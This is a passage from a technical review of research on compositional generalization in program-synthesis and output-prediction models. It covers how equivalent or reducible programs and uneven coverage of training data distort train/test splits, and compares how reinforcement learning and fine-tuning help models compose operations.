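The size of the scores fits this explanation. If a model answered each test program by running a single training program instead, its score could not exceed the threshold. The scores for thresholds from 25% to 95% are all below their thresholds. A model could exceed this limit by using different training programs for different inputs. This might be why the score in the first row is 4% and not 1%, although the paper's other figures for this condition are 0.4% and 1%.

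Pruthi and colleagues argue that a test composition should count as unseen only if it computes a function that no training composition computes. The original paper on the DeepCoder language, *DeepCoder* (2016), already required every test program to differ from every training program on at least one input. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) likewise treats programs as equivalent only if their outputs are identical on every input checked. Both rules require more agreement than the 95% threshold, so programs that agree on nearly every input can still count as different.

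### Which operations appear where

Equivalence is one of two factors that Pruthi and colleagues study. The other is module coverage, which is how well the training data covers the positions and neighbours that each operation has in the test. They measure the mismatch in positions as

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_i q_j(i)\,\ln\frac{q_j(i)}{p_j(i)}$$

where k is the number of positions, p<sub>j</sub>(i) is the share of training programs with operation i in position j, and q<sub>j</sub>(i) is the same share in the test. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if the two are identical and infinite if the test puts an operation in a position where training never does. A second measure, D<sub>pair</sub>, applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring operations.

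The next table compares three splits of the running example.

| Training programs | Test programs | Degree of shared equivalences | D<sub>pos</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| dbl, rev; dbl, srt; rev, srt | rev, dbl; srt, dbl; srt, rev | 2/3 | Infinite |
| dbl, rev; rev, srt; srt, dbl | rev, dbl; srt, rev; dbl, srt | 2/3 | 0 |
| The four programs that contain srt | dbl, rev; rev, dbl | 0 | 0.69 |

The first two splits share the same number of equivalences, but in the first split, srt is never the first operation in a training program. In the second, each operation occurs once in each position on both sides of the split. D<sub>pair</sub> is infinite for all three splits because a program with two operations is a single pair, so every new program is a new pair. The measure is useful only for longer programs.

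To create larger mismatches, Pruthi and colleagues favoured half of the operations at each position by up to 220 to 1 in training, then favoured the other half in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as D<sub>pos</sub> rose, for both direct and step-by-step models. For mismatched pairs, accuracy fell on the string operations, but on the lookup tables it fell only once some pairs were missing from training.

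The strongest bias also cut the number of different programs in training from 360 to 50, which could lower accuracy by itself. The researchers therefore trained models on equally few programs without the bias. The comparison showed that mismatched positions caused nearly all of the decline on the lookup tables and a smaller but significant part of it on the string operations.

The near-perfect scores of step-by-step models also depend on coverage. When the researchers trained these models on programs of one length and tested them on another, using the do-nothing operation as padding, the models did well only near the training length. The padding changes which operations occur where, so D<sub>pos</sub> and D<sub>pair</sub> grow with the difference in length. In an extreme case, Ramesh and colleagues trained step-by-step models on programs in which each operation stayed in its own position,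 and the models performed near chance when operations appeared in other positions.

Earlier work found a similar effect for smaller steps. Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate randomly generated finite-state transducers, simple machines that read a string and write another while moving between a few internal states. The networks learned each machine either completely or not at all, depending on how well the training data covered the moves between states. The threshold was roughly 400 examples per move.

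A step-by-step model can give the right final answer after getting intermediate steps wrong, so scoring only the final answer can overstate how well it composes. Pruthi and colleagues found such cases on the string operations, but on the lookup tables without equivalences, a correct answer always came with correct steps.

### Holding out a function also changes coverage

Pruthi and colleagues chose a threshold of 1% to catch even weak equivalences, but it may make the test harder in other ways. It sorts the 720 orders of the six string operations into only 14 classes, with an average of 51 programs each. Two of the classes they describe, with 38 and 24 programs, differ mainly in their last two operations. Programs in the larger class usually end by joining two strings or taking their union, and then shifting the letters. Programs in the smaller class end by taking a union and then joining.

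Holding out the second class would remove many programs with that ending from training. The test would then contain operations in unfamiliar positions as well as new functions, and unfamiliar positions lower accuracy by themselves. Part of the fall from 84% to 4% in the threshold table may therefore come from poor coverage of those positions in training.

In the running example, this side effect can make the split fail the atom check. On a list of three different positive numbers in random order, `rev(dbl(xs))` and `srt(dbl(xs))` agree when the list is in descending order, which happens one time in six. A 1% threshold therefore merges all four programs that contain `dbl` into one class. If that class is in the test set, training contains no `dbl`.

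Exact equivalence has a milder version of the same problem. There are four ways to split the six programs into three for training and three for testing so that the two sets share no functions. In all four, the test set has some operation in a position where it never appears in training.

The result on lookup tables does not depend on a threshold. Randomly splitting those programs leaves no function in both the training and test sets and should change coverage very little, yet direct models scored 0%. The cause of the low score on string operations is less certain, because lack of equivalence and poor coverage may both contribute.

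Two checks could separate them. One is to report D<sub>pos</sub> and D<sub>pair</sub> for every split in the threshold table. The other is to test step-by-step models on the split with a 1% threshold and no shared classes. These models can solve new functions without an equivalent program in training, but poor coverage lowers their accuracy, so a drop would indicate that coverage is part of the cause.

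### Predicting program outputs with Llama 3

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether equivalence matters for ordinary code by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on data from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from problems on programming sites such as LeetCode. The model receives a program and an input and must predict the output. Solutions to the same problem count as equivalent, even if they use different methods or libraries.

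1. The researchers picked nine functions that had six solutions each in the benchmark.
2. For none, five or all nine of these functions, they put four of the six solutions in the fine-tuning data.
3. They filled the rest of the data with programs for other functions, keeping the total at 100,000 examples.
4. They tested the model on solutions that were not in the fine-tuning data.

Accuracy rose substantially as more of the functions had solutions in training, but improved only slightly when none did. The pattern was the same when random strings replaced the function names, so the model was not simply connecting a name with its outputs.

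The effect varied between functions. For `distanceTraveled`, the model made real progress only if the training data included other solutions. For a few functions, such as `minLength`, it improved without them. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained similar functions under other names.

The researchers do not claim that equivalence alone caused the gains. The solutions sometimes differed greatly in structure, and unlike with the small datasets, the researchers could not control solution length, the order of operations or module coverage. There were also only nine functions, with two solutions each left for testing.

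Shared text could also explain the gain. LeetCode supplies the first line of each function, so solutions to one problem usually have the same parameter names even after the function name is removed. Some solutions may also be near-duplicates. The model could use these clues to match a program to its problem and apply what it learned about that problem's outputs, without detecting that two differently written programs compute the same function. Replacing the parameter names as well and removing near-duplicates would show how much of the gain remains.

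Llama 3's pretraining data may also have contained solutions to these problems, just as Olmo 3's data contained semantic duplicates of MBPP problems. The researchers tested the model before fine-tuning to check that it had not already learned to predict outputs. That test does not show whether the model had already learned what the functions compute. If it had, fine-tuning on a few solutions could be more effective than it would be for an unfamiliar function.

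## Compositions that a single operation can replace

Some programs contain two operations but would give the same result with only one of them. In the running example, reversing a list and then sorting it gives the same result as just sorting it. A model that has learned `srt` and ignores `rev` will therefore pass every test of "rev, srt", even if the split keeps that program out of training. The atom check makes this worse, because it guarantees that training contains `srt`.

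A program is reducible if a shorter program computes the same function. If an operation can occur twice, the three list operations give nine two-step programs, of which three are reducible. `rev, srt` and `srt, srt` are equivalent to `srt`, and `rev, rev` returns the list unchanged. Reducibility depends on the language. `srt, rev` needs two steps here but would need only one in a language with an operation for sorting in descending order.

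Shi and colleagues removed test tasks from their DeepCoder splits when a single operation could replace the composition. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) also studied the effect of including such reducible programs in the training data.

### Two kinds of irreducibility

They used arc-dsl, a language that Michael Hodel wrote for puzzles on small coloured grids. They kept 119 of its 160 operations, which rotate, mirror, recolour and stretch grids or compute properties such as a grid's width. The following program rotates the input grid I, then stretches the result horizontally by a factor equal to the width of I:

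```
hupscale(rot90(I), width(I))
```

It contains three operations, but its depth is 2 because it has two levels of nesting. As in the DeepCoder experiments, the model must write a program from a few example inputs and outputs, here three pairs of grids. The program must also work on 22 hidden pairs.

Ma and Anand define two conditions. A program is *structurally irreducible* if no shallower program computes the same function. Mirroring a grid horizontally and then vertically fails this condition, because the single operation `rot180` has the same effect.

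A prompt is *observationally irreducible* if no shallower program fits its visible examples. Suppose the target is "srt, dbl" and the only example is [1, 2, 3] → [2, 4, 6]. The program is structurally irreducible, but `dbl` alone fits the example. Changing the input to [3, 1, 2] rules out `dbl`, which would return [6, 2, 4] instead of [2, 4, 6].

The second condition implies the first. If a shallower program computes the same function, it fits any examples an experimenter could choose.

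### How the filters work

| Filter | What it does | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden pairs | Rejects 85 pairs of nested operations known to collapse, such as recolouring twice | Yes | Yes |
| Forbidden chains | Rejects longer chains of rotations and mirrors, which always reduce to a single operation or none | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with parts | Rejects a program if one of its own parts gives the same outputs on eight random grids | Yes | Yes |
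| Comparison with shallower programs | Rejects a program if a stored shallower program gives the same outputs on 29 varied grids | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of examples | Picks three visible pairs that rule out as many depth-1 programs as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Extra hidden pairs | Requires an answer to work on the 29 varied grids too | No | Yes |

The stored collection includes all 587 programs of depth 1 but only samples of deeper ones. With an early version that held 5,000 programs of depth 2, about half of the possibilities, reducible programs made up about 10% of the depth-3 training data. Ma and Anand then enlarged the sample to 33,000. As a check, they ran 500 of the depth-2 training programs on 1,029 grids and found two that a single operation could replace.

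The examples are chosen less thoroughly, by considering only alternative programs of depth 1, so the examples for a depth-3 program may still fit one of depth 2. Even at depth 2, a single operation fit the examples in 6% of the training prompts that had passed the filters.

Filtering reducible tasks out of the test set prevents a model from getting credit for composing operations when it has used only one. In early experiments, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, seemed to teach a model trained only on single operations to solve some depth-2 tasks. After Ma and Anand removed the reducible tasks from the test, the gain was zero.

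### What reducible programs do in training

Applying the filters to the training data changes what the model can learn. Ma and Anand fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 450 programs of depth 1 and 100 of depth 2, varying only how they chose the depth-2 programs. The table gives pass@64, in percent, on 500 irreducible depth-2 tasks.

| Depth-2 training programs | Examples chosen to rule out single operations | Examples chosen without this check |
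|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| Reducible | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The 18.3% average leaves out one of seven training runs, which failed to learn. Including it lowers the average to 16.4%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 6.9%. These scores allow 64 attempts per task. In one typical run, a single attempt succeeded 2% of the time. But a model trained only on depth-1 programs solved none of the 500 tasks even with 512 attempts each, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

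Ma and Anand conclude that neither kind of irreducibility is enough by itself. The lower-left cell shows that carefully chosen examples cannot make up for a reducible program, but it doesn't quite test their conclusion, since no choice of examples can make a reducible program's prompt observationally irreducible.

Operations missing from the training data might explain part of the failure. The depth-2 programs use 52 operations, and only 17 of these appear in the depth-1 training data. The model has to learn the other 35 from the depth-2 programs, and reducible programs may use fewer of them. Unfamiliar outermost operations can't explain the whole failure, because the outermost operation appears in depth-1 training for 61% of the test tasks. The overall score of 0.6% means the model scored at most 1% on those tasks, while the model trained on irreducible programs scored 25%. Unfamiliar inner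 operations, such as `width`, could still have contributed.

It is also unclear how many of the solved tasks required a new combination. With 250 irreducible depth-2 programs in training, pass@64 rose to 33.6%. One of these models solved tasks covering 139 of the 427 pairs of operations in the test, which Ma and Anand take as evidence that it had not memorised pairs. But the 250 training programs could have contained all 139 pairs, and they report no split that holds out pairs. The experiment shows that training on irreducible programs helps a model solve new tasks, but not how well the model combines operations it has never seen together.

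### Dilution or damage

Ma and Anand next replaced some of the 100 irreducible programs with reducible ones, and accuracy fell steadily. In their ICML 2026 workshop poster, they write that such data "actively destroys the signal", but their other results suggest a milder conclusion. They also trained models on fewer irreducible programs without adding reducible ones, so we can compare the two sets of scores (pass@64, in percent).

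| Irreducible programs | Reducible programs | Score with both | Score with the irreducible programs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 18.3 | – |
| 90 | 10 | 14.7 | Not tested |
| 75 | 25 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 25 | 75 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The last two columns differ by no more than two points, which is within the variation between runs. The reducible programs themselves had little effect. Accuracy fell because each one took the place of a useful example. A developer who can't filter a dataset could therefore make up much of the loss by adding more irreducible programs, at least at this scale.

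### Transfer to greater depth

Learning to write depth-2 programs helped little with deeper ones. The next table shows pass@64 in percent, from one run per model. Each model trained on the same 450 depth-1 and 100 depth-2 programs, plus a varying number of depth-3 programs.

| Test tasks | No depth-3 programs in training | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 | 20.4 | 18.2 | 24.4 | 28.2 |
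| Depth 3 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| Depth 4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Increasing the number of depth-2 programs to 250 instead raised performance on depth-3 programs to only 2%. Transfer to shallower programs was stronger, as expected, because every depth-3 program contains smaller compositions.

The depth-4 scores may overstate the transfer. Without any depth-3 training, the model did slightly better at depth 4 than at depth 3, which could be chance or a sign that some depth-4 tasks have shallower solutions. The filters rule out depth-1 solutions but only some at depths 2 and 3, and the scores are low enough that a few missed solutions would matter.

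### Reinforcement learning without new depth

Ma and Anand then tested whether reinforcement learning could add what fine-tuning had not. Their main method, GRPO, has the model write 64 programs for each task and reinforces those that score better than the rest.

It produced no composition in models fine-tuned only on depth 1. It raised depth-2 pass@64 by 2.1 points in a model fine-tuned on 100 depth-2 programs, but the gain was no longer detectable at 512 attempts. Depths 3 and 4 did not improve. Training on depth-3 tasks alone moved depth-3 pass@64 from 1.0% to 1.2%, a difference of one task.

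This is partly because training had few successes to reinforce. If all 64 attempts at a task fail, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A pass@64 of 20% at depth 2 and 1% at depth 3 implies that this happened for roughly four in five depth-2 tasks and nearly all depth-3 tasks.

It is probably not the whole explanation. Giving partial credit for a correct part of a program raised the share of attempts containing one from 18% to 36%, but did not detectably increase the number of tasks solved. Reinforcement learning also did not detectably improve a stronger model that started at 35% on depth 2.

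### Evidence that reinforcement learning teaches composition

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached the opposite conclusion using 25 string functions, such as sorting the characters or removing the vowels. They gave the functions meaningless names like `func_16` so that a model could not guess from the name what a function did.

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on single uses of all 25 functions until it knew them by name.
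2. They divided the functions into two sets with none in common.
3. They trained the model further on problems that used one set, rewarding only correct final outputs.
4. They tested it on compositions of functions from the other set.

This split is strict because no test function has appeared in a composition during this training, though every atom is familiar. It resembles Shin and colleagues' test with 30 Bash commands that the model had practised only individually. The table gives percentage accuracy on the held-out functions.

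| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning on compositions also raised accuracy on problems with four functions to about 15%, although no training problem had more than two. On problems with five functions, the trained model beat the model it started from by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. In arc-dsl, by contrast, more attempts closed the gap.

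The split has some leaks because three pairs of the 25 functions do exactly the same thing with different code. For example, `rotate_str` and `while_rotate` both move characters from the front of a string to the end. If the split separates such a pair, a held-out composition may have an equivalent in training.

Yuan and colleagues also chose the functions in each problem at random and mention no filter for reducible compositions. Their list includes sorting and reversing, so a test problem could be the string version of "rev, srt". Some functions leave some ordinary inputs unchanged. For example, reversing the order of words does nothing to a one-word string such as "tihess".

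These leaks probably don't explain the main result. A model that ignores one function should benefit most from reducible problems, and models without reinforcement learning on compositions often ignored the composition, doing so in more than half of their answers to three-function problems. They still scored far below 64% on two-function problems, so reducible problems can account for only a small part of the 64%. After reinforcement learning on compositions, this kind of error disappeared, and most remaining errors were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

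### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Yuan and colleagues | Ma and Anand |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict the output of a given composition | Find a program that fits three examples |
| Written reasoning before the answer | Yes | Not in the main experiments |
| Training on single operations | About 116,000 answers for 25 functions | 450 examples |
| Problems for reinforcement learning | 50,000 | 2,500 |
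| Main measure | One attempt | 64 attempts |

The most important difference is probably the task. A prompt such as `func_2(func_16(x), 3)` specifies which functions to apply and in what order, so each extra function adds one step. In arc-dsl the model has to discover the operations, and each extra level multiplies the number of possible programs. A model can therefore learn to carry out a given composition without learning to find one.

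The models also differed in how much training they had on the atoms. Yuan and colleagues claim only that reinforcement learning can combine skills a model already has, and they trained their model thoroughly on every function beforehand. Qwen's training included only 450 single-operation programs, which left out many of the operations. Qwen's failure to reach greater depth therefore doesn't refute their claim.

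Written reasoning may also matter, since step-by-step models did much better than direct ones in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. When Ma and Anand added automatically generated explanations to the training programs, depth-2 pass@64 fell from 33% to between 23% and 26%. Reinforcement learning then recovered 3 to 4 points but did not improve results at greater depths. This was a poor test of reasoning because the model often wrote one operation in its explanation and another in its program.

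The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement at depth 2. In one of Ma and Anand's runs, reinforcement learning raised the success rate for a single attempt from 2% to 11%, while pass@64 fell from 24% to 18%. They count this run as a failure, but single-attempt accuracy, which is Yuan and colleagues' main measure, rose more than fivefold. The choice of measure can't explain the disagreement at greater depth, where the string model improved both with one attempt and with a thousand.

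Ma and Anand suggest pretraining as the explanation. Their base model could not write arc-dsl at all, whereas Llama's pretraining data certainly included a great deal of Python with nested function calls. Reinforcement learning may have brought out a skill that Llama already had. The fine-tuning on single functions may even have suppressed that skill by teaching the model to stop after one. Testing the original Llama on nested calls, with the definitions in the prompt, would help check this.

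### Other experiments with reinforcement learning

Training on single skills rarely seems to be enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills improved each one, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same with operations on data structures, such as inserting items into a list. Reinforcement learning on sequences of operations did help, and it carried over to longer sequences better than supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

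Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, chained small arithmetic problems so that each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise had no effect. They describe this as "in tension" with Yuan and colleagues' result. The length of the training problems might explain the tension. Yuan and colleagues began with the shortest possible compositions, which a model sometimes gets right by chance, whereas a model that has never chained two problems may never complete three and so never earn a reward. The difference in task can't explain the tension, because these prompts also spell out the steps and the model reasons in writing.

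An experiment in arc-dsl could test following a composition separately from finding one. Researchers would give the model an irreducible program and an input grid and ask for the output, training it with reinforcement learning on programs of depth 2 and testing it on programs of depth 3. If accuracy at depth 3 rose on this task but not when the model had to write the program, the two papers would be describing different skills.

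## Measuring how far test programs lie from training programs

A split key treats all new programs as equally new, whether they differ from a training program in one detail or share nothing with any of them. Voigt and colleagues replace this yes-or-no distinction with two distances, one between the code of two programs and one between their outputs. They trained small models from scratch to write programs from examples, so they could measure how far each test program lay from the training data.

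### Seven million arithmetic programs

Their language has a single input, x, and nine operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. It has no constants, but programs can construct some. For example, `x - x` is always 0, so `exp(x - x)` is always 1.

Voigt and colleagues listed every program with up to six operations and ran each on inputs between −10 and 10. They discarded programs that rarely or never return a valid number, such as `log(x - x)`, which left about 7 million. Many of these compute the same function, because the researchers removed only duplicate code.

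A model receives 1,000 inputs with their outputs and must write a program that maps one to the other. The program counts as correct if it reproduces all 1,000 outputs, whatever the code looks like. The models have two to eight layers, and the largest has roughly 14 million parameters. Each model trained on a million programs, and each test used 1,000 other programs.

### Distance in code and distance in outputs

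To compare code, the researchers count small patterns in each program's syntax tree. Augsten, Böhlen and Gamper (2005) devised these patterns in *Approximate Matching of Hierarchical Data Using pq-Grams* to match records such as street addresses across databases. Each pattern consists of one node, its nearest ancestors and a few neighbouring children, with blanks where any of these are missing. Bogin and colleagues used similar local structures to predict which programs are hard. The researchers compress each program's counts into 32 coordinates, which give its position in a syntactic space.

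To compare behaviour, the researchers run each program on evenly spaced inputs, subtract the average output and divide by the standard deviation. They also compress the result into 32 coordinates, which gives a semantic space. Standardising the outputs keeps the shape of a program's curve but discards its height and scale.

Two programs can be close in one space and far apart in the other. These two differ only in the order of the subtraction:

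```
x - sin(x)        sin(x) - x

−                 −
├── x             ├── sin
└── sin           │   └── x
    └── x         └── x
```

The table compares them with two other pairs, before compression. Each pattern it counts has a node, its parent and three neighbouring children, the same size that Augsten and colleagues use in their worked example.

| Programs | Shared patterns | Correlation of outputs |
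|---|---|---|
| `x - sin(x)` and `sin(x) - x` | 5 of 9 | −1 |
| `x + x` and `log(exp(x))` | None | 1 |
| `x + x` and `x * x` | None | 0 |

Swapping the two sides of the subtraction changes only four of the nine patterns, those centred on the minus sign. But it negates every output, so the two programs' curves are as far apart as two standardised curves can be.

The second pair shares no code patterns, yet its semantic distance is zero because the programs return 2x and x, which become identical after standardising. A semantic distance of zero therefore doesn't mean that two programs compute the same function. In the third pair, the two trees have the same shape, but the code distance doesn't reflect this. Every pattern includes the operation, so changing the operation leaves no patterns in common.

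### Changing how often programs appear

In their first experiment, Voigt and colleagues assigned 80% of the programs to training and 20% to testing, then drew three kinds of sample from each side. The syntactic sample favours programs in sparsely populated parts of syntactic space, and the semantic sample does the same in semantic space. The diverse sample gives each function the same chance of selection, however many programs compute it. The table shows pass@1 in percent.

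| Training sample | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Semantic | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Syntactic | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

The model trained on the semantic sample lost about two thirds of its accuracy on the other two tests, although all the samples come from the same 7 million programs. The model trained on the diverse sample scored about 19% on every test, and even beat the syntactic model on the syntactic test. A shift in how often different programs appear can evidently reduce a model's accuracy by more than half, even when no region of either space is missing from training.

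The 30.5% may reflect an unusual set of functions. The researchers made a program's chance of selection proportional to its average distance from its five nearest neighbours. In the semantic space, programs that compute the same function are at distance zero from each other, so the formula, taken literally, would never select a program with five or more equivalents. The semantic samples may therefore consist largely of functions that few programs compute.

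### Testing outside the training region

For the second experiment, the researchers found the centre of each space and drew a boundary around it that enclosed 80% of the programs. They trained models on programs inside the boundary, then tested them on other programs inside it and on programs outside it.

| Space | Measure | Inside (%) | Outside (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | pass@1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | −0.2 |
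| Semantic | pass@10 | 35.9 | 36.6 | +2.1 |
| Syntactic | pass@1 | 18.8 | 13.0 | −30.5 |
| Syntactic | pass@10 | 41.6 | 30.5 | −26.6 |

Voigt and colleagues conclude that transformers can produce unfamiliar behaviour from familiar code structures, but struggle to produce unfamiliar structures.

The programs outside the syntactic boundary might simply be harder. Testing the same items on a model trained on programs from both sides of the boundary would have settled this. The first experiment gives some indirect evidence against it, because the diverse model did as well on samples that favoured sparse regions as on its own samples.

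A program outside the boundary also doesn't necessarily have a new structure. The researchers describe structural extrapolation as writing unseen combinations of tree parts, or programs longer than those in training. But a program can lie far from the centre just because it contains a rare pattern, which some programs inside the boundary may also contain.

### Larger models

Accuracy rose with computing power in every test, by about the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase. The scores inside and outside the boundary rose together in the semantic space, but the gap between them widened in the syntactic space.

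The widening gap is weaker evidence of a structural limit than it seems. If a model always lost 30% of its accuracy outside the boundary, the gap in points would grow whenever its accuracy inside grew. The gap in the table also grows with extra attempts, from 5.8 points at pass@1 to 11.1 at pass@10, even though the relative loss shrinks slightly.

Voigt and colleagues describe the steady but slow gains as a fundamental bottleneck of the architecture. However, their models cover a narrow range of sizes, and results on a closely related task followed a different curve. In *Towards Scaling Laws for Symbolic Regression*, Otte, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 6.5 to 93 million parameters to find a formula from 64 data points. As computing power increased a thousandfold, the share of formulas the models found exactly rose from about 3% to 60%, with no sign of levelling off.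 Each tenfold increase multiplied the success rate by about 2.7, so the gains in percentage points grew. These models had seen every test formula in training with different constants, so the result provides little evidence about composition. But it suggests that larger models might do much better on the arithmetic programs than 13% or 19%.

### Equivalent programs on both sides

Functionally equivalent programs can appear in both training and test in most of these splits, because Voigt and colleagues assigned programs individually and kept every version of each function. If the million training programs were a random sample of the 7 million, a test program with nine equivalents would have at least one of them in training 75% of the time. The researchers don't report what share of test programs actually have an equivalent in training.

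The syntactic boundary can also put equivalent programs on opposite sides, since two programs for the same function can have very different code. A model sees only inputs and outputs, so the form of the reference program can't by itself make an item harder. The 30% loss in accuracy outside the boundary must therefore come from differences in the functions there, perhaps because fewer of them have a version with familiar code.

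A model can solve an item outside the boundary with an equivalent program from inside it, as with the DeepCoder splits, so the 13.0% is an upper limit on how often the models wrote code of the held-out kind.

Programs with the same outputs have the same coordinates, so they always fall on the same side of the semantic boundary, and no test program outside it has an exact equivalent in training. The models solved 13.1% of these items by writing programs for functions they had never seen, so this part of the claim of semantic extrapolation is correct.

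The claim that nothing was lost is less certain. Only test programs inside the boundary can have equivalents in training, and these may raise the score there. Equal scores could therefore mean that the functions outside were easier and that the equivalents raised the score inside to match.

A supplementary experiment is consistent with this explanation. The researchers kept only the shortest program for each function, which removed equivalent programs from every split. Pass@10 was then slightly higher outside the semantic boundary (1.6%) than inside it (1.3%). For the syntactic boundary, it fell from 3.7% inside to 1.6% outside, a relative loss of 56%, so equivalent programs may have hidden part of the difficulty in the main experiment.

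These scores are very low, and the researchers take the overall drop as proof that alternative versions had acted as a "crutch". But the training set was also ten times smaller. Training on 100,000 programs with the alternative versions left in would show how much of the drop comes from the smaller training set.

### Whether the models only interpolate

Voigt and colleagues also measured the distance from each test program to its nearest neighbour in training. When they tested a model on a different kind of sample from the one it had trained on, the programs it solved were closer to its training data, on average, than the ones it failed. The diverse test, where nearly every program had a close neighbour, showed almost no difference. They conclude that the models interpolate between known programs rather than build new ones from parts, and call this "fuzzy behavioral retrieval".

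A test program's nearest-neighbour distance is probably more informative than which side of the boundary it falls on. A program just outside the boundary may be right next to a training program, while one inside may be far from any. The strictest geometric definition of interpolation has a similar problem. It requires a point to lie within the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that in more than 100 dimensions a new point almost never lies within the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that most test points do lie within the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, but that even there accuracy was more strongly related to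 closeness to the training data than to being inside the hull.

But the link between closeness and success doesn't show how the models solved the programs. A function that many programs compute is more likely to have an equivalent program in the training set, at a semantic distance of zero, and it also has more correct answers for a model to find. Such functions would be both closer to training and easier to solve, even for a model that composed every program from scratch. Comparing solved and failed items with the same number of equivalent programs would remove this effect.

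Transformers can, in principle, do more than interpolate. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers to predict how a row of zeros and ones changes over time. Each new value depends on whether the number of ones in three neighbouring cells is odd or even, and those three cells can form eight patterns. During training, Gray never scored the models' predictions for one of the eight. Changing any single cell of this hidden pattern reverses the answer, so a predictor that copies the answer from the most similar patterns would always get it wrong. Some of the transformers still predicted it correctly, with accuracy as high as 100%.

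The models could learn the hidden pattern because they predicted several steps in a row, so a wrong value for the pattern caused later errors that training did penalise. In short training runs, only 8 of 80 models learned it.

In a second test, closer to program synthesis, Gray trained models to identify which two operators connected a set of numbers, holding out one of the 49 possible pairs. The models were more accurate on the held-out pair than every similarity-based method tested. These results show that a transformer can go beyond interpolation when its training provides the right evidence, but they do not show that the arithmetic models did so.

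### The apparent conflict over new functions

The arithmetic models did no worse on new functions than on others. This semantic result seems to contradict Pruthi and colleagues, whose direct models scored close to zero on sequences of operations that computed a new function. The two experiments differ in both the task and the definition of a new function.

Direct models have to carry out the operations they are given, whereas the arithmetic models have to work out which operations to name. A model can answer with `sin(x) - x` without calculating a sine, because the interpreter does that when it runs the program.

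Other experiments confirm that these are separate skills. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on coloured-grid puzzles. One version wrote a Python program for each puzzle, and the other predicted the output grid directly. The two versions solved 18.8% and 15.3% of the test puzzles respectively, but mostly different ones, and this held when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. Writing programs worked better for puzzles that combined several concepts.

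Training can also improve a model's ability to predict program outputs without improving its ability to fix software. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on step-by-step records of Python execution. Its accuracy at predicting outputs rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, stayed at about 18%. That benchmark requires much more than composing operations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

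Definitions of a new function differ just as much. Under the 1% rule that Pruthi and colleagues use, even occasional agreement with a training program means a function isn't new. In the arithmetic experiment, a function is outside the boundary if its standardised curve is far enough from the centre. Such a function may still closely resemble one in training, or agree with it exactly on many inputs.

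Voigt and colleagues describe `sqrt(x * x)` and `x` as equivalent, but the first returns 3 for an input of −3. The two programs agree on every positive input, which is half of the range used here, so the 1% rule would put them in one group. But they are far apart in the semantic space, because their outputs are uncorrelated for inputs between −10 and 10, so one could be in training and the other in the test of new functions.

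The direct models' scores on new functions depended heavily on how much agreement the rule allowed. Applying the stricter 1% rule to the arithmetic programs outside the semantic boundary would show how many still count as new.

Variety in training may also contribute. The arithmetic models saw a million different programs, while most of the direct models saw at most a few hundred sequences of operations. To isolate the effect of the task, a model could be trained to predict the outputs of the arithmetic programs, with the same region held out. If it failed where the program-writing model succeeded, the two results would be compatible.

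### From small models to language models

The arithmetic experiments used only small models with no pretraining, which wrote their answers without intermediate reasoning. The programs had one input variable and at most six operations. Voigt and colleagues acknowledge that extending the semantic space to general-purpose languages would be difficult, because programs in those languages can loop forever or change stored data.

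The inputs always came from the same range in training and testing, so the semantic test doesn't cover unfamiliar numbers, which can hurt performance. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested transformers that find formulas from data. The best one recovered 31% of the formulas from inputs within its training range, and markedly fewer from inputs outside it. A conventional search program recovered about 45% in both cases.

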